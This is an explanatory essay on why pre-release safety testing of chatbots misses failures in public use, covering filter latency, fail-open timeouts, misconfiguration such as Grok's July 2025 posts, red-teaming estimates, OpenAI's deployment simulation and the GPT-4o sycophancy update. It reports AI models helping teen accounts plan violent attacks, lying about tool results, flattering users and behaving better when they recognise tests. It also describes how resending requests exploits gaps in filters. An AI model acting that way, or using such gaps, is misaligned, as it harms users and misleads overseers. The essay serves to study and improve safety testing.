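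Even clinicians don't fully agree on what a good response to someone in distress is. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge such responses, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

A company with heavy traffic could still overlook these users. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. To test how a model responds to such people, the company has to think of them first and then look for them deliberately.

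Teenagers are a more obvious group. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it originally specified one ideal behaviour for all its users and added protections for under-18s as ChatGPT grew. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested how ten chatbots responded to teenagers who talked about violence. They set up accounts as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues (Engadget, *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). They based the scenarios on real attacks in the US and the EU (Security Management, *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*).

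In a summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, the campaign group concluded that eight of the ten chatbots were "regularly willing" to help. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) reports that those eight gave detailed advice on targets and weapons more than half the time. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, which counts more than 700 responses. Snapchat's My AI and Claude mostly refused, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

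Meta AI's result is hard to reconcile with the Canadian audit, in which only 5% of attacks on Meta AI succeeded. The auditors covered different subjects and approached them more gradually, and the chatbot may also have changed between the two studies. Someone who had read only one study would badly misjudge how Meta AI behaves under the other's conditions.

The tests from teenage accounts don't show whether age affected the answers, because a chatbot that helps a 13-year-old plan a shooting might help anyone. Researchers would have to ask the same questions from adult accounts to find out. The tests also ended before OpenAI began rolling out its age estimates in January 2026, so they can't show whether those estimates help.

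### Risks that build up over a conversation

Most safety benchmarks consist of single prompts or single replies, but some dangers are visible only over a longer conversation. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he hasn't slept for two nights and feels invincible. Fifty messages later, he asks for the fastest route for a 15-hour drive. A filter that checks only the latest exchange will miss the danger, because the request looks like an ordinary travel question on its own.

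Weak signs can add up to strong evidence over a conversation. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is in danger, and a certain kind of remark is twice as likely to come from someone in danger as from anyone else. One such remark raises the chance that the user is in danger from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is too low for any sensible filter to act on. A filter that judges each message separately will never get beyond 0.2%, however long the conversation lasts. If the filter considers the remarks together, each further one doubles the odds, and after ten the chance is just over 50%. This assumes that the remarks are independent. Real people repeat themselves, so in practice it would take more than ten.

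Long conversations can also weaken the model's own refusals. In August 2025, after cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges. In its example, ChatGPT at first gives a crisis line number to someone who mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows. Separately, a classifier used for filtering sometimes underestimated the severity of content and failed to block it. A test made up of short conversations would have missed the weakening of refusals, which can happen without anyone intending it, although patient attackers also exploit it.

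Microsoft had run into this problem in February 2023, when it released a chat version of its Bing search engine to the public. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and became hostile or declared its love. In one two-hour conversation, it insisted to a New York Times reporter that he didn't love his wife. Some users provoked this behaviour deliberately, but Microsoft also said that long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

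A limit on turns is a crude control, but it doesn't depend on a classifier. It keeps conversations close to the length at which the product behaves well. It also affects everyone, and many users complained that it had made the chatbot useless. Microsoft later raised the limit in steps to 30 turns.

OpenAI still allows long conversations and has tried to make them safer. By October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further way to address dangers that emerge over separate chats. A model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consider when the same person returns. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only in cases involving suicide,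 self-harm or harm to others.

In the company's own tests, these changes increased safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within one long conversation and by 39% across several. These increases are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% increase could take a model from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored lower for factual accuracy (4.34 out of 5) than for relevance (4.93), so ChatGPT will sometimes become cautious, or fail to become cautious, because of something the user never said.

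The form of a conversation can change as well as its length. Once a chatbot can use tools, its filters have to read logs of searches, commands and results instead of questions and answers. Pham, Vu and colleagues tested existing guards on such logs in *UNIGUARD* (2026). The smallest version of Qwen3Guard had F1 scores between 75 and 85 on four standard sets of prompts, but only 10 on a set of agent logs and 4 on a set where it had to apply a rule supplied with each case. Another guard, built to apply supplied rules, scored 88 on the rule set but 7 on the agent logs.

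These sets contain different cases, so the scores don't isolate the effect of form. The study's next experiment gives better evidence. Pham and colleagues rewrote each of 1,000 ordinary safety cases as a prompt, a reply, a longer conversation and two kinds of agent log, then trained the small guard on all the versions. Its score on the separate set of agent logs rose from 10 to 66, while its scores on the standard prompts and replies changed by no more than about one point. The guard was evidently large enough to judge agent logs but needed training examples in that form.

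### Does an established company already know its users?

OpenAI or Google might reply that distribution shift is mainly a problem for newcomers. A company with years of conversations can sample its own traffic to see which languages people use, how they phrase things and how long they talk. It can then test a new model or filter on the mix of conversations that the public will supply.

If a company replaces a model with a slightly better one in the same app, most people will keep asking much the same things the following week. Recent conversations are therefore a far better guide to what people will ask the new model than any public benchmark. They are still imperfect, because what people ask changes over time and in response to the new model's answers.

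Past conversations are a less reliable basis for tests when the audience is changing. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in December 2026, so at least a third of the later users weren't among the earlier ones. If the newcomers resemble earlier users, the old conversations still represent them well, but if many are younger or write in other languages, the records will underrepresent those groups just when they are growing fastest. People the product served badly may also have stopped using it, leaving few examples of the conversations that most need testing.

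A company may also have records of conversations without knowing what is in them. OpenAI had nearly three years of conversations with people showing signs of mania or delusion before it added such conversations to its standard tests. Microsoft had been experimenting with earlier versions of its chatbot, Sydney, in India since late 2020, and in November 2022 someone posted examples of its hostile replies in a complaint on Microsoft's support forum. Microsoft launched the chatbot publicly less than three months later.

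Developers testing a new feature may have no relevant records. Years of chatbot questions and answers contain no records of people using an agent, and nobody knows what people will ask an image editor to do until they have one. A company that uses another firm's model to build a new product, such as a companion app for teenagers, also starts with no conversations of its own, and even a complete record of ChatGPT's traffic would come from different people using a different product.

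## Overload, timeouts and configuration errors

The fourth premise is that the service the public uses differs from the one that testers examined. Most tests check whether a filter recognises harm in a message the tester gives it. In public use, the filter must also receive the message, finish in time and connect to software that acts on its verdict. The library's filter could recognise every question about an ending and still let one through on a busy evening because its verdict came too late.

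### The delay that filters add

Suppose an input filter takes 0.2 seconds, and the model then takes 0.5 seconds to start its reply and writes 50 tokens a second (all invented figures). A 500-token reply takes 10 seconds to write. If an output filter checks only the complete reply, and takes 0.2 seconds, the user waits 10.9 seconds to see any text. If it checks chunks of 50 tokens, at 0.2 seconds each, the first words appear after 1.9 seconds. If the app shows text as the model writes it, while the filter runs alongside, the first words appear after 0.7 seconds, but some of the text shown may be harmful.

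Companies that sell models to developers often let them choose whether safety checks must finish before users see a reply. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to its guardrails software, describes a default in which every check finishes before the user sees anything, and a faster, less safe option that displays the reply immediately. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default that checks each chunk of the reply before sending it, and an asynchronous option that sends chunks while the checks are still running.

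Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the faster option's risks in the most detail. By default, Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. With the "Asynchronous Filter" setting, Azure sends the text immediately, and Microsoft guarantees the filter's result only within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. That is roughly 170 English words, enough for a short set of instructions. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter's result covers 991 characters that the app has already received. The app can then delete them from the screen, but the user may have already read or copied them.

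Microsoft recommends the default setting for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous setting for uses such as internal tools and creative writing. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* gives developers another reason to switch, because users have reported that turning on the asynchronous filter fixes slow, jerky replies. A test that checked only the filter's verdicts could give the same result before and after that change.

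OpenAI also delays some replies. According to its *Safety checks*, OpenAI may hold back a reply to a user who seems to be breaking its rules, run further checks, and show nothing if those checks fail. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra checks that can delay some replies on those two subjects in both ChatGPT and its developer products.

### When requests arrive faster than filters can check them

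Suppose a company's filters can check 1,000 requests a second and 1,500 arrive. The queue grows by 500 every second, so after four seconds 2,000 requests are waiting and a new one will wait two seconds. If the app allows two seconds for the check, a third of requests will time out from then on.

Filters with two thirds of the capacity they need will fail to check at least a third of requests in time. The share stays at a third only if the filters drop requests whose time has run out. If they work through the queue in order and check expired requests too, they produce verdicts too late to use. The queue keeps growing, and soon almost every request times out, which can leave almost no users protected.

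The company has to decide beforehand what happens to an unchecked request. A wrapper that fails open lets it through, while one that fails closed blocks it. The table shows one hour of the best case, again assuming that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and that the filter catches 99% of the harmful requests it checks. It leaves out ordinary false alarms.

| In one hour, with 5.4 million requests | Fail open | Fail closed |
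|---|---|---|
| Requests that go through unchecked | 1.8 million | 0 |
| Harmful requests that get past the filter | About 18 | Fewer than 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked for lack of a check | 0 | 1.8 million |

The model's own training may still refuse some of the 18. Failing closed stops nearly all of them, but it turns a safety fault into an outage for a third of users, and retries can make the outage worse. If everyone who gets an error tries again a second later, 2,000 requests arrive in the next second and 1,000 of them fail.

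Failing open raises the filter's miss rate during that hour from 1% to about 34%. If *u* is the share of requests that go unchecked and *m* is the miss rate among the rest, then

overall miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

Over a whole year, *u* should be much smaller than a third. If it is 1 in 1,000, a filter that misses 1% of harmful requests in tests will miss about 1.1% in practice, which hardly matters. But a filter that misses 1 in 10,000 in tests will miss about 11 in 10,000 in practice. Timeouts therefore matter most for the best classifiers, because testing their judgement alone understates their miss rate by the largest factor.

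Occasional gaps in filtering also help people who keep resending a blocked request. If the filter skips 1 request in 1,000 at random, someone who sends the same blocked request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it past the filter at least once. Account monitoring should detect the hundreds of blocked attempts if it is still working.

As with thresholds, a company can choose a different rule for each kind of harm. If a check fails to run, the system could block the message when the check was for weapons, but let it through when the check was for mild rudeness. The company could also keep a filter that needs less computing power in reserve for busy periods.

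### What providers document

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers OpenAI's models on Azure, describes a system that fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The reply arrives with the usual success code, and the only warning is an error message in the filter's results. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message. An app that does so can withhold the reply, and so fail closed, but one that checks only whether the filter blocked something will display the reply as if it had passed. Microsoft's *Content filtering* already included this rule in October 2024.

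Google sells a filter called Model Armor, which companies can attach to its models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform can skip the check and process the request anyway when Model Armor is unreachable, has an error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud warns that unscreened text can "occasionally" get through as a result. But if the customer's filter settings are missing from a region, the request fails.

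Gateway software, which connects apps to various models, can also change what happens when a filter fails. LiteLLM, one such gateway, blocks the request by default when Model Armor returns an error, but developers can set it to let the request through. The same error could therefore block a request in one app and not in another.

These documents cover services for developers, so they don't show what the ChatGPT or Gemini apps do when a filter times out. Microsoft doesn't say how often timeouts happen, and Google says only "occasionally", which could mean 1 request in 100 or 1 in 10 million. Companies rarely publish how often their filters time out or how many exchanges skip a check, so this is the least measured of the four premises.

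A few support forum threads show that customers run into problems with their filters, but not how often. In an April 2026 thread on Microsoft Q&A (2026), customers found that Azure was rejecting their requests because of an invalid filter policy, and the service resumed after they attached new filters. In another thread on Microsoft Q&A, a filter worked when the customer tested it directly but apparently not when requests came through an agent. The person answering suspected a fault in Microsoft's platform, but nobody had confirmed it.

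### How one team chose its output filter

*Output guardrails* (2024) describes how the developers of GOV.UK Chat, a UK government chatbot that answers questions about public services, chose an output filter. They wrote it on 9 July 2024, after red-teaming had exposed problems that they didn't think they could solve by rewriting the chatbot's instructions.

The team considered making a separate call to a language model for each rule that an answer had to follow. This would show which rule an answer had broken, and each check could use a different model. But it would cost more, take longer and use more of the team's limited number of calls. With five rules, for example, each answer would need six calls, one to write it and five to check it. A limit of 600 calls a minute would then allow 100 answers a minute, compared with 300 if a single call checked all five rules.

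Running the five checks at the same time would remove only some of the delay, because the answer can't be sent until the slowest check finishes. If each check is slow 2% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the five will be slow almost 10% of the time.

The team chose to run the safety filter as a single call to GPT-4o after the chatbot wrote each answer. This approach had been accurate in their tests, and they wanted enough time to test the whole system before the live pilot. They accepted that one complicated prompt might fail in ways that several simple ones wouldn't. They also chose not to train a model for the task, so they would have no evidence on whether one would have done better.

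They planned to watch false alarms closely, because too many would make the chatbot less useful, and they considered misses acceptable in a closed pilot. That suited a small trial but would be much harder to defend for a service open to everyone. The record doesn't specify what the chatbot should do if the GPT-4o call fails or takes too long, and testing the filter's accuracy would not have revealed this gap.

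### The wrong settings

A filter can also be fast and accurate but have the wrong settings. Microsoft lets customers attach one set of filters to a model and another to an agent built on that model, and the agent's set completely replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model has a filter for violent content, but the agent's settings don't apply that filter to its tools. The agent can then send violent content to a tool, or receive it from one, without any check for violence. Someone who tested only the model would expect more protection than the agent's users get.

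Even the names of the settings can mislead customers. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation said the "Low" setting flags everything of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest choice, but also called it the "least restrictive". A customer who trusted that description could easily set the threshold the wrong way round.

The best-documented configuration fault in a public chatbot affected Grok, which replies to posts on X when users mention it. Jewish Insider reported that on 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him.

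xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025) blames a software update that the company made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok was already receiving. They told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When the post was hateful, Grok tended to continue in the same spirit. xAI says it identified the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, and that the language model itself hadn't changed.

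xAI says that before it connects a new model to Grok's account, it tests the model alone and then the whole system, including the system prompt and the kinds of people who use X. If this account is right, even thorough tests could have been irrelevant, because by the morning after the update the public was using a different system prompt. Staff noticed bad replies that morning but didn't disable Grok on X until about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

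Outsiders can't verify xAI's explanation, and it may be incomplete. xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The day after the posts, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave another explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Engadget, 2025, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). If the deliberate change contributed, the failure was partly due to a bad decision rather than an accident.

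Members of Congress also raised the possibility that the posts reflected biases in the model's training which the usual safeguards had been hiding. xAI's finding that the model was unchanged doesn't rule this out, because a model can have a weakness that appears only under certain instructions. A separate output filter might have blocked the posts whatever their cause. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI, after learning of the posts, said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that xAI previously had no such filter or had one that was too weak.

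### How far ordinary engineering can help

Faults like these should be easier to prevent than jailbreaks, because they are usually accidents and nobody searches for a new one after each repair. Engineers have dealt with overloaded servers and bad updates for decades. They can send 3,000 requests a second to a test copy of the service to see what breaks, keep enough spare capacity for busy hours, and set up an alarm for when the share of unchecked replies rises. They can also test every version of the product once a minute with a message the filter should block, so the company finds out within about a minute if one version has lost its filter.

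Changes to a chatbot's instructions need a different check, since Grok's software was running normally while it produced the posts. After the incident, xAI tested its fix by recreating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. Running such tests automatically after every software update, not only before a new model goes live, would probably have revealed the problem much sooner.

These measures cost money, and some of the spare capacity will sit idle most of the time. They also need constant upkeep because the service keeps changing. In May 2025, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, which xAI attributed to an "unauthorized modification". According to the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), xAI promised new checks so that nobody could alter Grok's prompts without review. Less than two months later, a software update caused the July fault by bringing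 back old instructions. A review of deliberate prompt changes could easily have missed this.

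## What pre-release tests measure and what they miss

A company can learn a good deal about its wrapper before release, but each test reproduces only part of public use. The library could ask its chatbot 500 prepared questions about endings, pay crime readers to try to trick it, or try it at one branch for a week. It could also run a new filter alongside the old one and record which messages the new one would have blocked, or have a new chatbot answer last month's questions. The table gives the usual names for these methods and shows which of the four premises (volume, opponents, users and the live service) each one leaves largely untested.

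| Method | What it samples | What it yields | Premises left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Prompts that somebody wrote or collected | Share of prompts handled correctly | All four |
| Red-teaming | Attacks by recruited people or programs | Successful attacks per hour or per query | Volume, users, usually the service |
| Limited beta | A small share of real users | Ratings, complaints and usage | Opponents, and volume in part |
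| Shadow deployment | Live traffic, while the old filter stays in charge | Share of traffic the new filter would block | Opponents, and the service in part |
| Deployment simulation | Past conversations with new replies | Frequency of each tracked misbehaviour | Opponents, new users, the service, and volume for very rare failures |

Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, so they work well for comparing two versions of a product, but their scores don't show how often a product will fail in public use. OpenAI keeps sets of difficult prompts from real use that made earlier models misbehave. In figures from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of the difficult prompts about sexual content, whereas 0.11% of its replies in ordinary use contained disallowed sexual content. The difficult prompts about non-violent crime produced no unsafe replies, but ordinary use produced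 11.4 per 100,000. OpenAI still used such prompts to test GPT-6 Astra, along with human red-teaming, the only method in the table in which a person reacts to a refusal.

A limited beta can produce rare failures that the company doesn't notice. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, releasing a new version to 1% of users for a week produces 7 million conversations. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations should happen about seven times. But companies usually judge these trials by averages, such as the share of replies that users liked, and seven bad replies are too few to noticeably change an average. The 1% will also include few determined attackers, who have only a week to find a way past the filter.

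Shadow deployment runs a filter on real users' conversations without blocking anything, so nobody tries to get around it. It counts the exchanges the filter flags, but somebody has to read a sample of the unflagged ones to find harmful exchanges it missed. Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment could therefore measure how often its classifiers would have refused, but the company relied on red-teaming to find what they would miss.

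None of these methods fully tests the live service. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service chatbots at the digital bank Nubank, describes a simulator that ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes. It caught failed calls to software tools and a configuration that lacked the component for reading such calls. But the developers had substituted imitations for any tools that could change a customer's records, so the simulator did not test delays, stored data or the behaviour of the bank's own systems.

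### Estimating what the testers haven't found

Even a long red-teaming exercise leaves some attack methods undiscovered. Testers can apply the Good–Turing estimate to their own log to gauge how much those methods matter.

Say the testers have got an ending out of the library's chatbot 1,000 times, and a librarian sorts the successes by type, such as asking for a plot summary, asking in Welsh, or asking for the last line. Fifteen of the successes are of a type that appears only once in the log. The estimate is then

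share of further successes that will be of a new type ≈ successes of a type seen once / all successes = 15/1,000 = 1.5%.

This works because we can treat a success chosen at random from the log as if it were the next to arrive. It would be a new type only if no other success in the log shared its type, which is true for 15 of the 1,000.

If the public then gets 100,000 endings, about 1,500 should come from types missing from the log. Those 1,500 could all use different methods or all use the same one. The estimate doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because it ignores failed attempts. It also depends on how types are defined, since a librarian who counts each language as a separate type will find more types that appear only once.

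The 1.5% holds only if later successes come from the same population of testers, using the same methods in the same proportions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of its classifier system with two exchange classifiers, although no participant had found one that drew fully detailed answers to every question. Nobody could have used a log of the participants' successes to predict what those experts would do. Testers who copy one another also distort the estimate, because a trick that five people repeat no longer counts as seen once, even though the methods nobody has tried are as common as before.

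Repairs also change the proportions. If the library blocks every type in the log, it might conclude that it has solved 98.5% of the problem. That would be roughly right for readers who come across endings by accident. But a reader who wants the ending will try something else when his old method stops working, and may well find one of the types missing from the log.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

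OpenAI has started to forecast a model's failures by giving it real conversations before release, a method it announced in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure in a July paper:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
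2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. A grading model checks every reply for each tracked kind of misbehaviour, using instructions that the researchers have fixed in advance. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
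5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

For example, if the chosen message is the fourth in a conversation, the new model receives all four messages and the old model's first three replies, then writes its own fourth reply.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or advice on self-harm, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

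Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulator after the model's release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the actual rates.

### How accurate the simulation was

The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common from one model to the next. In the nine categories that the difficult-prompt tests also covered, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Across all categories, including those without difficult-prompt tests, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

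Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores couldn't show a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the difficult prompts were right seven times and the simulation nine times. The simulation's advantage therefore came partly from categories where the older tests no longer produced failures.

The 92% also depends on hindsight, because it covers only the rates that changed by half or more, and nobody knows before release which rates those will be. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts were right 16 times.

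Predicting the rate itself is harder than predicting its direction. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
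| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately, and assuming no change would have been far off. But it did not predict that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become more than twice as common. It also underestimated the rate of the calculator problem by a factor of 21, while assuming that the old rate would continue would have been off by a factor of about three.

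Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming unchanged rates. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but the researchers had chosen in advance to judge it by an average score. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, the score for a category is

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*))/*N*,

where lower is better. This measures how surprising the real count would be to someone who believed the forecast. Common misbehaviour affects the average most, so the simulation's large gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled its loss on made-up facts. The calculator problem accounts for most of what remained. The result thus depends heavily on a few categories, but it still means that OpenAI had no proof that its elaborate method beat the simplest possible forecast.

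The two methods also do well in different cases, which the comparison doesn't show. Assuming no change works well when rates change little, and many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. But the simulation was closer to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and large changes are the ones a company most needs to be warned about.

### Why the largest errors came from the simulator

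A forecast can go wrong because people have started asking for different things or because the simulated product differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the simulator again, this time on conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. The conversations now matched those in the real product, so any large gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulator. The gap between the two simulated rates showed the effect of using older conversations. In ratios,

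total error = simulator error × conversation error.

With a perfect simulator, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold calculator error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulator used different software to produce replies than the real product did, and they have since corrected the mismatch.

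If they are right, later forecasts should improve, but these results can't show by how much. The results also don't show that changes in what people ask are generally unimportant. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same app, a few months apart, and old conversations are easiest to reuse in that case. The researchers warn against extending the result to a model that can do something substantially new.

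Conversations may become outdated sooner than the release schedule suggests. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. The researchers note that changes to the system prompt could explain some of this variation, but they now think that using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

### Whom and what the simulation leaves out

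The main study included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, the developer interface, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which users can choose for more privacy. People may well save their most sensitive questions for that mode. All the models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering, so the rates may not apply to the faster versions that many people use.

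The simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, adding more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That is plausible for ordinary conversations, but someone trying to get past a refusal writes the next message in response to it. The method also has the volume limit described earlier, so it will probably miss very rare failures.

For a wrapper, the study's biggest gap is that it measures misbehaviour in the model's replies and gives no separate results for filters. Some of the wrapper's controls may have affected those replies, because OpenAI measured both the simulated and the real rates with its "full safety-sampling stack", according to a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). But the results can't show how many harmful messages an input filter missed, how many harmless ones it blocked, or what happened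 when it timed out.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That makes WildChat accurate enough to be useful for ordinary chat, but it is much less useful for agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehaviour closely tied to tool use or long tasks, and the errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled have at most two user messages.

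Agents create a further difficulty, because an unreleased agent that can use real systems during a test might delete files or leak data, which is the kind of harm the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools. When the simulating model had access to the original task, a matching copy of the code and records of earlier tool results, a model asked to pick the real log from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, it chose the simulated log only 11.6% of the time.

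OpenAI later used deployment simulation to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested and its tendency to take this into account. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will produce misleadingly good results.

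Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 1% of all others. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests but misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in about 0.11% of tests and 0.96% of real conversations. Testers would underestimate the rate of misbehaviour in real use almost ninefold, and a larger test of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

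Williams and colleagues checked how well GPT-5.2 could recognise OpenAI's tests. In fresh sessions, they gave it complete transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved schoolwork or people informally trying out the model.

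A model that can recognise a test when asked may not bring it up unprompted, so the researchers also examined the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while doing the work. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, this reasoning explicitly mentioned the possibility of being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It discussed how people were overseeing the model in 62% to 76% of those samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Monitoring models also judged that such reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments. On all three measures, the simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

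Recognising a test and behaving differently is a problem more for the chatbot's model than for separate filters. A simple classifier can't reason about whether it is being tested, so it gives the same text the same score before and after release. It can still do better on familiar benchmarks than on new material, as Qwen3Guard did, but researchers can expose that weakness by testing it on fresh prompts. Fresh prompts don't solve the problem for a model that can recognise a new test as easily as an old one.

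Test awareness can still affect filters, however. If the model writes more cautious replies during a test, the output filter will have fewer difficult ones to judge. A probe that reads the model's activations might also behave differently if those activations change when the model suspects a test. A filter that reasons before giving its verdict could in principle recognise a test itself.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a report on the model's tests, in September 2026. Six days later, the company added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also consider its findings on evaluation awareness.

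### The GPT-4o update

Sometimes the tests don't check for the problem that later appears. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

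OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the tests that preceded the release. Benchmark results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and dangerous subjects such as suicide. None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy.

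Employees who specialised in the model's behaviour also talked to it. Some thought it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial with users had a weakness that adding more users would not have fixed. One of the measures OpenAI considers in such trials is how often users give replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI had also used this kind of feedback as an extra reward when training the update, and believes this helped cause the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A model trained to give replies that people like will probably do well on a test of whether people like its replies.

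By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the updated model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. This failure in the model's behaviour could happen even if every filter worked as designed, because a flattering reply usually contains nothing that a classifier for weapons or hate is built to detect.

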